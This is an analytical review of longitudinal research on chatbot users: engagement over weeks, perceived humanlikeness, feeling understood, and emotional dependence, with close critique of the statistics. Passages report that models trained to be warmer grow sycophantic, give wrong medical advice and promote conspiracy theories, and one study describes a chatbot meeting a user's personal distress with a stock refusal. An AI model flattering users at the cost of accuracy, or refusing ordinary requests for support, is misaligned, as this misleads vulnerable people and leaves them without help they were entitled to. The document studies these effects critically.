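The change over 20 conversations matters because developers usually train chatbots partly on people's preferences. Raters choose the better of two replies to the same message, and the training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. Most of these judgements come from single interactions, when a relationship-seeking model is most appealing.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendlier models scored 11 points higher on engagingness than the reserved models in the first conversation and 4 points higher in the twentieth. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the reserved models would have caught up in the seventh week, but the researchers stopped after the fourth, and such trends often flatten.

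Making the 7 points disappear may also make a chatbot less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to give warmer replies and then tested them on tasks where mistakes matter. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models gave wrong medical advice more often and promoted conspiracy theories, and their performance dropped most when the user expressed vulnerability.

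Kirk and colleagues' steering vector did much less damage to ability. At the doses used in the trial, scores on most standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 2 to 5 per cent of the unmodified model's, but sycophancy changed more. Participants' helpfulness ratings did not reflect this change, perhaps because users often miss a chatbot's errors, as Jones and colleagues' students did.

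Developers could collect ratings after weeks of use, or give later ratings more weight. Kirk and colleagues are hopeful about this because participants in their study grew to like the reserved models. They are less sure that people would keep using a plainer chatbot long enough for this to happen. The study paid participants to come back every weekday, but outside it, someone who finds a chatbot boring on the first day can switch to another.

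## Do users come to see the chatbot as more humanlike?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated their chatbot between a tool and a friend in the first week, and the gap in ratings between the friendly and reserved versions hardly changed after that. Ratings of humanlikeness may stabilize just as early. The three-factor theory predicts that they fall as the chatbot becomes familiar, and Computers Are Social Actors predicts that they stay level. None of the theories described earlier predicts a steady rise, but Ho and colleagues expected one when they asked students to talk to ChatGPT every evening for a week as if it were a friend.

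### Five evenings with ChatGPT, five with a journal

Ho and colleagues recruited 86 students at a university in Singapore. Of these, 13 missed a compulsory briefing, 15 failed to follow the instructions or finish the surveys, and 6 withdrew. The remaining 52 had an average age of 21, and more than four in five were women.

Each student spent one working week chatting and another keeping a journal, for at least five minutes each evening between 8 and 11 p.m. The researchers randomly assigned 27 students to chat first and 25 to write first, with a weekend between the two weeks. In the chat week, students used the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. They pasted in a standard prompt that made its replies friendly, talked about whatever they liked, and kept to the same chat window all week. The journal was the no-chat control, which also gets people to put their day into words but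 without receiving replies.

Students filled in the questionnaire at the end of each week. In the table, *d* is the average difference between each student's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The Bayes factor is how likely the answers would be if chatting made a difference, divided by how likely they would be if it made none. A value above 1 favours a difference, and a value between 1/3 and 3 counts as weak evidence.

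| Rating | After chatting | After journalling | *d* | *p* | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 2.98 | 0.25 | 0.078 | 0.67 |
| Animacy (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.019 | 2.13 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | −0.04 | 0.764 | 0.16 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0.01 | 0.970 | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.51 | −0.02 | 0.879 | 0.15 |
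| Perceived empathy (0 to 100) | 67.80 | 51.62 | 0.74 | below 0.001 | above 100 |

Perceived empathy differed most between the weeks, by 16 points out of 100, and animacy was the only Godspeed scale with a significant difference. Students' ratings of likeability and perceived intelligence were six or seven times as likely if chatting made no difference as if it made one. The safety result means little because students' answers to its three items agreed poorly with one another. Trust in AI, general attitudes to it and dependence on it did not differ either.

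The researchers also compared ten measures of wellbeing and found a difference in one. Self-esteem was slightly lower after chatting than after journalling, at 2.63 against 2.72 on a four-point scale (*p* = 0.045). They suggest that a conversation leaves less room than a journal for thinking about oneself, which may be true. However, ten independent tests would produce at least one result this strong by chance about 40 per cent of the time, and Ho and colleagues want the finding replicated.

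### Alive but not human?

Ho and colleagues conclude that users may see chatbots as "separate living entities" that lack human qualities. This is coherent, since people already see cats as alive but not human. They explain it through mind perception, arguing that the students credited ChatGPT with agency, which made it seem alive and responsive, but not necessarily with the capacity to feel. This explanation is a guess, because the survey had no questions about agency or the capacity to feel.

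The conclusion that ChatGPT came to seem more alive but not more human depends on the *p*-value for animacy (0.019) falling below the conventional threshold of 0.05 and the one for anthropomorphism (0.078) falling above it. The differences were similar, at 0.28 points for animacy and 0.22 for anthropomorphism, and their margins of error overlap almost completely (0.05 to 0.50 and −0.02 to 0.45). To support the conclusion, the researchers would have to test whether animacy differed by more than anthropomorphism did. They report no such test, and with 52 students a gap of 0.06 points would very probably not be statistically significant.

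The wording of the scales could produce a gap that small. One anthropomorphism item is about movement, which doesn't suit a text chatbot. If students gave it the same answer in both weeks, the other four items must have differed by about 0.28 on average to give the overall 0.22, and 0.28 is also the figure for animacy. Two of the animacy items are partly about responding, and students will naturally rate a program higher on them after it has answered them for five evenings than in a week when they haven't been chatting with it. Ho and colleagues report only the scale averages, so these explanations remain possibilities.

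The averages are also too low to support the claim that users believed ChatGPT was alive. After the chat week, both ratings were just above 3 (one was 3.28), and 3 is the middle of the scale, where someone with no opinion would end up.

The students did not rate AI before the study began, so the difference could come from a rise after chatting, a fall after a week of journalling, or both. The students who chatted first gave their journalling ratings a week after their last chat, and any effect that lasted until then would make the difference look smaller. The students may also have been rating different things. After chatting, they had in mind a ChatGPT that had been friendly on request all week, but after journalling they may have been thinking of the one that helps with coursework.

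Because participants were surveyed only once, at the end, the study also can't show whether five evenings had more effect than one would have. As the researchers acknowledge, there was no neutral or unfriendly chatbot for comparison, so the friendly prompt may have mattered more than the repetition. A chatbot's manner can certainly make a difference. Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap of 0.75 between their humanlike and plain chatbots after 10 to 20 minutes, more than three times the difference in this study, though their versions were extreme.

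The safest reading is that ChatGPT seemed slightly more alive and slightly more human after the chat week, by similar amounts, but the evidence for either change is weak. Ho and colleagues measured nine main outcomes, and the animacy result would not remain significant under the strictest commonly used correction for multiple tests, though the perceived empathy result would. In the four-week study by Hwang and colleagues, humanlikeness and animacy ratings also moved together, dropping by similar amounts in the second week and then partly recovering.

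### A robot that seemed more alive each week

Mauliana, Ashok and colleagues (2025) found a much larger rise in animacy in a much smaller study, *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students*. Thirteen students at a German university talked with a humanoid robot called EMAH once a week for four weeks. The robot ran on a small language model that the researchers had trained further on everyday conversations, and it kept a summary of what each student had said.

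Before each meeting, the students rated the robot on seven-point scales. Disturbance is how creepy or uncanny the robot seems.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Before meeting 1 | Before meeting 2 | Before meeting 3 | Before meeting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 3.08 | 3.27 | 4.38 | 4.85 |
| Sociability | 4.42 | 4.67 | 4.38 | 4.40 |
| Agency | 5.17 | 5.33 | 5.15 | 5.06 |
| Disturbance | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.62 |

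Only animacy changed significantly. The robot seemed more and more alive, but about as sociable, capable of acting and creepy as before. This is weaker support for Ho and colleagues than it seems, because the questionnaire differs from the Godspeed and its animacy items cover how humanlike the robot seems as well as how alive, natural and real. Animacy scores would therefore rise whether the robot came to seem more human or merely more alive.

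The timing of the rise suggests that repetition was not the only cause. Ratings hardly changed after the first conversation but jumped after the second, which the robot opened by summarising what the student had said the week before. A robot that remembers the previous week may well seem more alive. In the third meeting, the robot also began to switch topics by itself if one had gone on too long. Because its behaviour changed from meeting to meeting and there was no comparison group, we can't tell how the thirteen students would have rated a robot that stayed the same.

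Animacy rose again in the third meeting even though the conversations were not going well. They shrank from about 18 minutes to 12, and the researchers had noticed slow replies and speech-recognition errors. One student compared talking with the robot to talking with a four- or five-year-old.

### Wanting company

Princeton researchers Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano followed far more people and had a proper control group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, one group used the chatbot Replika and the control group played the *New York Times* games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished, 78 of them in the Replika group. Participants rated how humanlike their chatbot or game was on days 7, 14 and 21.

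Guingrich and Graziano tested how five other measures changed, but not humanlikeness, and the paper gives no average humanlikeness for any of the three days. Their data are public, so someone else could use the three ratings to work out whether humanlikeness rose, fell or stayed level over the three weeks.

The result still wouldn't show whether users came to see the chatbot as more alive or as more human, because the humanlikeness score combines the two. It averages four scales with 22 questions in all: six about feelings such as pain and love, four about consciousness, five about agency, and seven Godspeed-style word pairs, including dead / alive and machinelike / humanlike.

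On day 1, before participants knew whether they would get the chatbot or the games, they said how much they wanted someone to talk to, support and company "right now". In the Replika group, the people who wanted company more later saw the chatbot as more humanlike. The correlation was 0.34 on day 7, 0.45 on day 14 and 0.38 on day 21. Among the game players, the correlation was close to zero, although some of them did credit the games with a mind, perhaps as people do with an opponent.

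Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's third factor predicts this, but loneliness, which the researchers measured with a standard 20-question scale, had no relationship with humanlikeness (0.03). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that loneliness reflects a lack of company but not the urge to do something about it. Somebody who has been lonely for years may have stopped wanting to meet anyone, and so has no particular reason to look for humanlike qualities in Replika.

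An older study, *Connect With Me* (Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues, 2021), had a similar result. In 2020, 58 people used Replika for at least five minutes a day for two weeks. How humanlike they found it was unrelated to their lasting need to belong (correlation 0.05), but had a correlation of 0.25, just short of significance, with their wish to see or message friends at that moment. Both studies weakly suggest that a passing wish for company matters more than a lonely disposition, but they used different questions, and the 0.25 correlation could easily be noise.

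The three-factor theory also implies that ratings should fall if the chatbot satisfies the user's need for company. The chatbot apparently didn't satisfy that need in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. The Replika group wanted company more than the game players did on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), and the groups did not differ on day 1 or day 21. So for at least two weeks, the Replika users kept whatever reason this need gave them to see the chatbot as humanlike.

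### From wanting company to social impact

Guingrich and Graziano's main result links wanting company to humanlikeness, and humanlikeness to social impact. Participants rated Replika's effect on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), with 4 as neutral. The impact score is the distance from 4, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" both count as 3. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the link between wanting company and social impact humanlikeness accounts for.

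The model predicts that a Replika user who wanted company one point more than another user on day 1 will rate Replika 0.54 points more humanlike. Among people who wanted company equally, each extra point of humanlikeness went with 0.30 points more social impact. Multiplying the two numbers gives an *indirect effect* of 0.16, the part of the difference in social impact that runs through humanlikeness. The model also predicts a *direct effect* of 0.13 by all other routes, so the indirect effect is a little over half of the total of 0.29.

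The indirect effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.33, and the direct effect was not significantly different from zero, so humanlikeness might account for a small part of the total effect or nearly all of it.

Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a mechanism, in which people who want company see the chatbot as human, and its apparent humanity then carries over into their relationships with other people. A mediation analysis can't establish that, because it only divides up correlations in an order the researchers chose. They randomly assigned people to Replika or to games, but they didn't randomize how much people wanted company or how humanlike they found Replika.

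The causal order is reasonably safe for the first link, since participants reported wanting company before they had met the chatbot. It is not safe for the second, because participants rated humanlikeness and social impact in the same three surveys. A woman who feels that her evenings with Replika have made her more patient with her mother may therefore see Replika as having more of a mind. Social impact would then be increasing humanlikeness, and the data would look the same.

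A third factor, most obviously enthusiasm for AI, could also drive both ratings. Guingrich and Graziano tested which of 29 characteristics measured on day 1 best predicted humanlikeness ratings. The more cautious of their two statistical models kept six, five of which were beliefs or attitudes about AI. The sixth, wanting company, had the smallest weight. The method shrinks every weight towards zero, so the comparison of weights is rough. Still, an enthusiast might well rate Replika as both more human and more helpful.

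The control group gives another reason for caution about the link between humanlikeness and social impact. Among people who played word games, the mediation model again linked each extra point of humanlikeness to about 0.3 points more social impact, as it did for Replika. The correlation between people's average scores was weaker for the games (0.33 against 0.52), and in the individual surveys it was significant only on day 7. Still, it is hard to believe that word games affected anyone's friendships by seeming human. Some people may simply give higher ratings to whatever they have been doing every day, which would explain part of the link for Replika too. That explanation fits the link from wanting company to humanlikeness less well, because it was 0.54 for Replika and only 0.08 for the games.

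The social impact was also only what people believed it to be, and their scores on a separate 18-question measure of social health were unrelated to how humanlike they found the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano could test the second link directly by randomly assigning people a humanlike or a plain chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for a single conversation, and then following those people's relationships for some weeks.

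### Weeks and years

*How Does Children’s Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?* gives the clearest picture of how humanlikeness ratings change over time. It reports on 8- and 9-year-olds who were asked about a social robot on six occasions. Their ratings peaked after the first meeting, stayed level briefly and then fell, as the three-factor theory implies. One group of children gave moderate to high ratings and the other gave low to moderate ratings. Children who had already seen real robots in the media were more likely to be in the higher group, which is some evidence against the idea that familiarity makes machines seem less human. Adults typing to a chatbot may behave differently, but a study with a single survey at the end, such as Ho and colleagues', would miss a peak like this.

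Christoforakos and colleagues had adults rate Replika on the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale after the first and second weeks, but they don't report a comparison between the two. The average after the second week was 2.55, below the middle of the scale. The number of minutes people spent with Replika was not significantly related to how humanlike they found it (0.18), but the intensity of their conversations was (0.38). Participants rated intensity every day on a scale from small talk to their innermost thoughts and feelings.

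Social penetration theory would lead us to expect this, although the theory is about closeness. But the finding is again a correlation, and people may confide more in a chatbot that already seems human to them. Closeness rose early and levelled off after the third day, while the time people spent with Replika fell from about 19 minutes on the first day to 8 on the last.

How humanlike a chatbot seems over time may also depend on how it uses what it learns about the user. Araujo and Bol (2024), in *From speaking like a person to being personal*, followed 179 people through repeated conversations with an agent that could personalise what it said. They measured humanlikeness, trust and privacy worries, among other ratings, and concluded that the effects of personalisation and repeated exposure depend on each other. Ratings of a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations may therefore be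 a poor guide to ratings of one that remembers them.

The evidence on years of use comes from how people write to a chatbot instead of how they rate it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyzes about 756,000 turns from the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers. The participants had been using ChatGPT for almost two years on average. The researchers had GPT-4o label every user message for signs that the writer was treating the program as a person, such as calling it "you", saying "please", using slang or greeting it.

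About 22 per cent of the users' messages had at least one of these signs. The share stayed between 20 and 30 per cent over time, even as ChatGPT's language became more humanlike, with more first-person talk and shows of empathy. Computers Are Social Actors predicts a steady share like this, since a habit of typing "please" need not change when the chatbot's language does.

These signs are broad, however, and "please" and "you" are weak evidence of what someone believes. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated AI as more conscious after a month with a friendlier model, and users could undergo the same change without writing any differently. The donors also all had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the data leave out anyone who tried ChatGPT, found it too much like a machine and gave up.

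## Do users come to feel that the chatbot understands them?

In Ho and colleagues' study, students felt better understood after a week of chatting than after a week of journalling, but the researchers surveyed them only once a week, so it is unclear whether the feeling began on the first evening or built up over all five.

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran a five-week study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. In the summer of 2024 they assigned 89 people to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi, with 21 to 23 people on each. They asked these people to talk with their chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about personal matters, such as stress at work, relationship trouble or physical symptoms, or to try to make friends with it. Another 60 people went on using the internet and AI as usual. Everyone filled in a survey at the start, in each of the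 next four weeks and at the end, including a scale of how emotionally responsive and understanding AI seemed.

By the end, perceived empathy had risen by 34.73 per cent in the active group and by 8.93 per cent in the usual-use group, though the usual-use group's rise was not significant. These figures appear to be averages of each person's percentage change, which exaggerates rises. If one person's rating goes from 2 to 4 (up 100 per cent) and another's goes from 4 to 2 (down 50 per cent), the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is a rise of 25 per cent. Subtracting the usual-use group's figure removes some of this distortion.

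The researchers' regression model, which adjusts for people's first answers, gives a safer estimate. In that model, the active group rated AI 0.52 points higher on the five-point scale than the usual-use group, with an uncertainty range of 0.25 to 0.78. The difference is about an eighth of the scale's full length.

Of the four chatbot groups, ChatGPT users gave the lowest ratings at the start, and their ratings rose the most, by 56.94 per cent. Chandra and colleagues suggest that they may not have seen any empathy in ChatGPT until they used it for personal matters. But the same rise is a larger percentage of a lower starting score, and a group of 23 that happens to start lowest will tend to move towards the average anyway. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and some may have left because their chatbot did not understand them.

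### What the task changed and what time changed

Chandra and colleagues found that the gap between the groups did not widen significantly from one survey to the next for any rating. If the chatbot had seemed more understanding the longer people knew it, the gap should have widened. The results therefore fit steady growth less well than a single increase soon after people began to use the chatbot for personal matters.

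Low expectations probably account for part of that step. In the active group, 59 people gave higher empathy ratings at the end and said that the chatbot's emotional intelligence had met or exceeded their expectations. Of these, 22 had expected little or none. Another 18 people gave the same or lower ratings at the end, and ten of them said the chatbot had fallen short of their expectations, for instance because it didn't talk naturally or listen actively. Expectancy violation theory predicts both reactions. It also predicts that experienced users will be less surprised. Among the ChatGPT users, people who already used AI more than once a week rated its empathy about a point lower than the others did, though this comparison included only 23 people in total.

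The effect of the task is harder to isolate because the two groups differed in several ways. The active group talked to a chatbot every day about personal matters, and most had the most expensive subscription. They rated the chatbot they were using, while the usual-use group rated AI in general. A third group that used a chatbot daily for recipes and spreadsheets would have shown how much the personal subject matter contributed.

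The closest available comparison is Kirk and colleagues' trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. People who discussed personal matters rated how well they felt understood 3.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who debated policy with the same models. Chandra and colleagues' 0.52 would be 13 points on that scale. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the subject of conversation explains only part of the effect.

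Feeling better understood did not clearly make the chatbot seem more human. Agreement that the chatbot "behaved and talked like a human" rose by 23 per cent in the active group and 8 per cent in the usual-use group, but the difference was not significant. Only ChatGPT users showed a significantly larger rise than the usual-use group. However, Chandra and colleagues compared four products on 20 measures, and about four of those 80 comparisons would be significant by chance alone. Individuals whose humanlikeness ratings rose more did tend to report larger rises in perceived empathy, with a correlation of 0.46.

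The active group also did not become more dependent on AI than the others, at least on a scale that covers over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control. Scores rose by about 9 per cent in both groups. At the end, 13 of the 89 active users and 9 of the 60 others had at least one of these symptoms, about 15 per cent of each group. A third of the active group agreed that they used AI as a primary source of emotional support, against 8 per cent of the others. But the researchers had asked them to use it that way for five weeks, and the study ended before anyone could see whether they continued.

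### One poor reply

Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, had users rate each reply separately to find out which ones matter, because a rating at the end of a week covers dozens of replies. The 109 participants worked at a large technology company, and each held at least five conversations with one of four chatbots over about four weeks. Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4, one of them with instructions to be empathic, and the others ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

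The researchers collected 695 conversations, averaging ten replies each. After each conversation, the user rated every reply from very poor to very good, both for empathy overall and on seven dimensions, including whether the chatbot recognised the user's feelings, understood their goals, responded appropriately and recalled earlier details. Users could also mark empathy as irrelevant to a reply, and they did so for just over half of the replies. They then rated the conversation as a whole.

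Conversations with at least one poor rating scored 0.66 points lower overall on the five-point scale, while instructing GPT-4 to be empathic raised its score by 0.35. Users can therefore notice a lapse more than a generally sympathetic manner.

The poor reply may not have caused all of this drop. The same person rated the replies and the conversation, so someone in a bad mood would mark down both. Users also rated the conversation just after looking through it for faults, which probably made a single fault affect their rating more. And the conversations with "at least one" poor reply include some with several.

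Some of the failures came from misreading what the user wanted. One participant typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning how to adopt leadership skills, and got advice on adopting a child. Others came from answering too soon. When a participant worried about several projects, the chatbot gave seven productivity tips. The participant called them overwhelming, and the chatbot apologized and gave three more tips. The participant rated that reply poor and called its empathy superficial. Someone who wrote about the guilt of suing their sister got a stock refusal and a suggestion to see a professional, and described the exchange as a cry for help met with "I can't help you".

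Longer conversations offer more chances for such a failure. The averages Suh and colleagues report imply that about a quarter of their conversations contained a poor reply. If every reply carried the same independent risk, that risk would be about 3 per cent, and the share of conversations with at least one poor reply would grow like this:

| Replies in the conversation | Chance of at least one poor reply |
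|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 60 | 82% |

The true figures for long conversations are probably lower, because poor replies tend to cluster with particular users and topics. In the study, conversations with a poor reply were longer, at 11.7 turns against 9.5 for the rest. Extra turns may have given the chatbot more chances to fail, but failures also add turns. For example, one participant needed four rounds of feedback to get a usable training plan for a backpacking trip.

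A longer exchange also gives the chatbot time to recover from a poor reply. Suh and colleagues did not test whether one poor reply among sixty does as much harm as one among ten, but social penetration theory suggests it should do less, unless it comes early.

Some failures can happen only over repeated conversations. In *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied young adults who used a companion called Auri on a messaging app for up to two weeks. Of the 18 they interviewed, 17 valued its recall of earlier conversations, and 15 said its replies suited their feelings and made them feel supported. But 16 complained of forgetfulness or sudden changes of subject or mood, mainly in a plainer version that remembered facts but did not carry an emotional state from one day to the next. If a chatbot sympathizes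 with a student about her father on Thursday and greets her with a joke on Friday, neither conversation contains a mistake, but she may still feel that it did not take in what she told it.

### Why the ratings rise in some studies and fall in others

The rise that Chandra and colleagues found seems to contradict the results of Kirk and colleagues, whose participants' ratings of how understood they felt fell by 1.70 points out of 100 each week. In a smaller study, Fan and Liu's *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, 16 adults in China with mild or moderate distress talked to Baidu's Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks. Their rating of its empathy also rose, from 2.5 to 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the study had no comparison group.

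| Study | First rating | Topics | Chatbot | Feeling of being understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Before the assigned use began | Users' choice, within five personal themes | Four commercial chatbots | Rose |
| Fan and Liu | Before the first session | Users' choice | Ernie Bot, set up to be supportive | Rose |
| Ho and colleagues | After a week of chatting or journalling | Users' choice | ChatGPT, prompted to be friendly | Higher after chatting |
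| Kirk and colleagues | After a week of conversations | Menu of 25, either personal or political | Llama 3.1, from cold to very friendly | Fell |

The timing of the first rating is the most convincing explanation. The studies that found a rise compared people who had been using the chatbot with people who had not, or with the same people beforehand. Kirk and colleagues' participants had five conversations before they first rated how well the model understood them, so any jump at first contact had already happened. Croes and Antheunis likewise took their first rating after a conversation, and they also found that perceived empathy fell.

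Both results could therefore be true of the same person. Someone's rating might rise by 13 points when they first confide in a chatbot, as in Chandra and colleagues' study, and then fall by 1.70 points a week. Over the three weeks between Kirk and colleagues' first and last surveys, it would fall by about 5 points, leaving it about 8 points above where it began.

Such a decline could have appeared in Chandra and colleagues' weekly surveys as a narrowing gap between the groups. But 5 points out of 100 is only 0.2 on their five-point scale, a change that a study of 149 people could easily miss.

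Differences in conversation topic explain less. Kirk and colleagues' participants had to choose from a menu, and in political conversations the chatbot always argued for the proposal, which is unlikely to make people feel understood. Chandra and colleagues' participants could talk about whatever had happened that day, and one wrote about turning to ChatGPT in tears after a fight with a partner. This freedom may well have made them feel better understood. But perceived understanding also fell among Kirk and colleagues' participants who discussed their personal lives, so being assigned a political topic can't be the reason for the fall.

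The choice of model may affect how high the ratings are, but there is little sign that it determines whether they rise or fall. In SENSE-7, GPT-4 scored higher for empathy than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 only when it was instructed to be empathic. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendlier versions made people feel better understood, but their ratings also fell faster. Among people whose chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations, those with a friendlier version were 13 points out of 100 more likely to think it remembered them.

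The questions researchers ask may affect the results more than the models they test. One of Kirk and colleagues' questions was whether the AI "really understands me". Someone could rate a chatbot as fully responsive and still hesitate to say that it "really" understands them, and that hesitation may grow as the replies become familiar. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask the same questions before the first conversation, straight after it and weekly after that, and compare the answers with those of a group that does not use a chatbot.

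### Feeling understood by a program

People's accounts show how some can feel understood by a chatbot they know is automated, and why others can't. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from 100 employees of a technology company after a single session in which a GPT-4o chatbot led them through 11 questions about a stressful situation at work.

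Several people mentioned empathy, though the researchers had not asked about it. One wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", and another thought the chatbot was trying too hard. Others accepted the chatbot's manner. One called a message "kind" while knowing it was automated, and another could tell it was a bot but felt that it was trying to be understanding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the difference to what people already believed about AI.

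Fan and Liu interviewed people after four weeks of conversations, and some described mixed reactions. When Ernie Bot wrote "I hear you", one participant knew it was following a script, but "part of me wanted to believe it understood". Another told it things they couldn't tell their friends, because it would not judge them. A third said that confiding in an AI felt less embarrassing, since it burdened nobody. For these people, knowing it was a machine was part of the attraction. A minority stayed unconvinced and found its sympathy formulaic or repetitive.

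The conversations may also have changed how people described their troubles. The overlap between participants' wording and Ernie Bot's rose from 14.8 per cent in the first week to 31.6 per cent in the fourth, and people who rated it as more empathic tended to borrow more of its language. The study had 16 participants, so that link is weak evidence. But it suggests that perceived empathy may also rise because people begin to describe their problems in the chatbot's terms, which makes its replies seem more apt.

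People can feel understood without sympathetic language. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), which tested chatbots that coach people to exercise, some participants gave their highest empathy ratings to the version designed to show none. A language model's scores of the conversations confirmed that this version expressed less empathy.

Suh and colleagues' participants offer a possible reason. When asked which of the seven dimensions mattered most, they ranked the chatbot's understanding of their perspective and goals first 54 times and its recognition of their feelings first 36 times. One explained that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful".

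## Do users become emotionally involved with the chatbot?

People who feel understood by a chatbot may start to spend more time with it, tell it more and rely on it. Kirk and colleagues found that their participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot over four weeks, which is one sign of this. But they paid the participants to talk to it every weekday. Outside a trial, people choose how long to keep using a chatbot, which makes the evidence on emotional involvement hard to interpret.

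### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three ways of talking to ChatGPT and one of three kinds of topic. Some people typed, some could speak aloud with a version instructed to be engaging, and some could speak aloud with a version instructed to be emotionally distant and professional. For topics, some got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on their most treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

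The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which covers compulsive or unhealthy habits. Neither the way of talking nor the kind of topic significantly affected any of the four.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of ChatGPT conversations, done by a language model, for signs of emotion such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Personal prompts led to more of these signs from both users and the chatbot. The chatbot's engaging voice showed more emotion than its neutral voice, but users did not show noticeably more emotion in response. ChatGPT's typed replies contained more emotional signs than either voice, although the researchers had expected more in speech.

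A null result from 981 people is informative but not conclusive. With about 327 people assigned to each way of talking, the study would usually have detected a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but would probably have missed one half that size. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they missed any earlier changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the month, although finishing paid $100.

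Across all groups, people were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month than at the start. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from ChatGPT, the season, or answering weekly questionnaires about loneliness.

### The time people chose to spend

The daily five minutes added up to 140 minutes over the month. Most participants stayed close to that, but they could use their accounts as much as they wanted, and a few used them far more. These heavy users seemed to differ from the other participants.

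| What varied | Who decided | Outcome after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, neutral voice or engaging voice | Researchers | No significant difference |
| Personal, practical or open topics | Researchers | No significant difference |
| Time spent with ChatGPT | Participants | People who spent longer were lonelier and socialised less; the heaviest users also became more dependent and reported more problematic use |

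The last row doesn't show that using the chatbot more makes people lonelier, because nobody assigned participants an amount of use. Suppose the student's closest friends go abroad in the second week of the trial. She sees fewer people, talks to ChatGPT for an hour a night, and is lonelier by the end of the month. Her data would fit the idea that heavier use causes loneliness, even though her friends' departure caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. Adjusting for how lonely she was on the first day would not help, because her friends had not left yet.

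In their summary of the trial's results as of spring 2025, Phang and colleagues did report some effects of the assigned conditions. People who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. Those assigned personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. These figures come from an analysis that held constant the time people spent, which was probably unwise.

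The time people spend with the chatbot may depend on the condition they were assigned, so comparing people who spent equal time can mislead. If a pleasant voice kept all kinds of people talking for 20 minutes a day, while typing kept only the loneliest for that long, the 20-minute talkers would be less lonely than the 20-minute typists even if the voice had no effect on loneliness. Something like this may have happened, since the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the tenth of people who used ChatGPT most. Comparing the assigned groups without adjusting for time spent avoids this problem, so that comparison is more reliable.

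### How common is emotional talk?

In the trial, the researchers told people to chat every day, and told some to chat about personal things. To see what people do unprompted, Phang and colleagues analysed more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations. To protect privacy, no human read them. A language model checked each one for 25 signs. It looked first for broad signs, such as loneliness or dependence, and looked for narrower ones, such as affection, only if it found a broad one.

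The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak with ChatGPT in real time, because they expected it to attract the most emotional use. In an earlier check of nearly 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotional use had appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", people who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

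Even among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, the typical user showed a given sign of emotional involvement in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations, or never. Only the top tenth showed these signs regularly, and a handful of people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

An average is misleading when a few users are much more emotionally involved than the rest. If nine users in ten show affection in 1 per cent of their conversations and the tenth does so in 40 per cent, the average is 4.9 per cent, which matches none of them, and the tenth user accounts for more than four-fifths of the affectionate conversations. A study of 50 or 100 people might include only a few such users or none, so its average ratings could easily stay flat even if some users become emotionally involved.

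The team also put a short survey on the ChatGPT website and got 4,076 replies. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among power users, who were slightly more likely to do so and slightly more distressed when its voice or personality changed. The researchers also had English conversations from about 400 of the respondents. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more affection towards it and asked it for support more often, so what people reported roughly matched how they talked. But the respondents may not be representative, because they chose to answer a pop-up on a website, while the voice feature had started out on phones.

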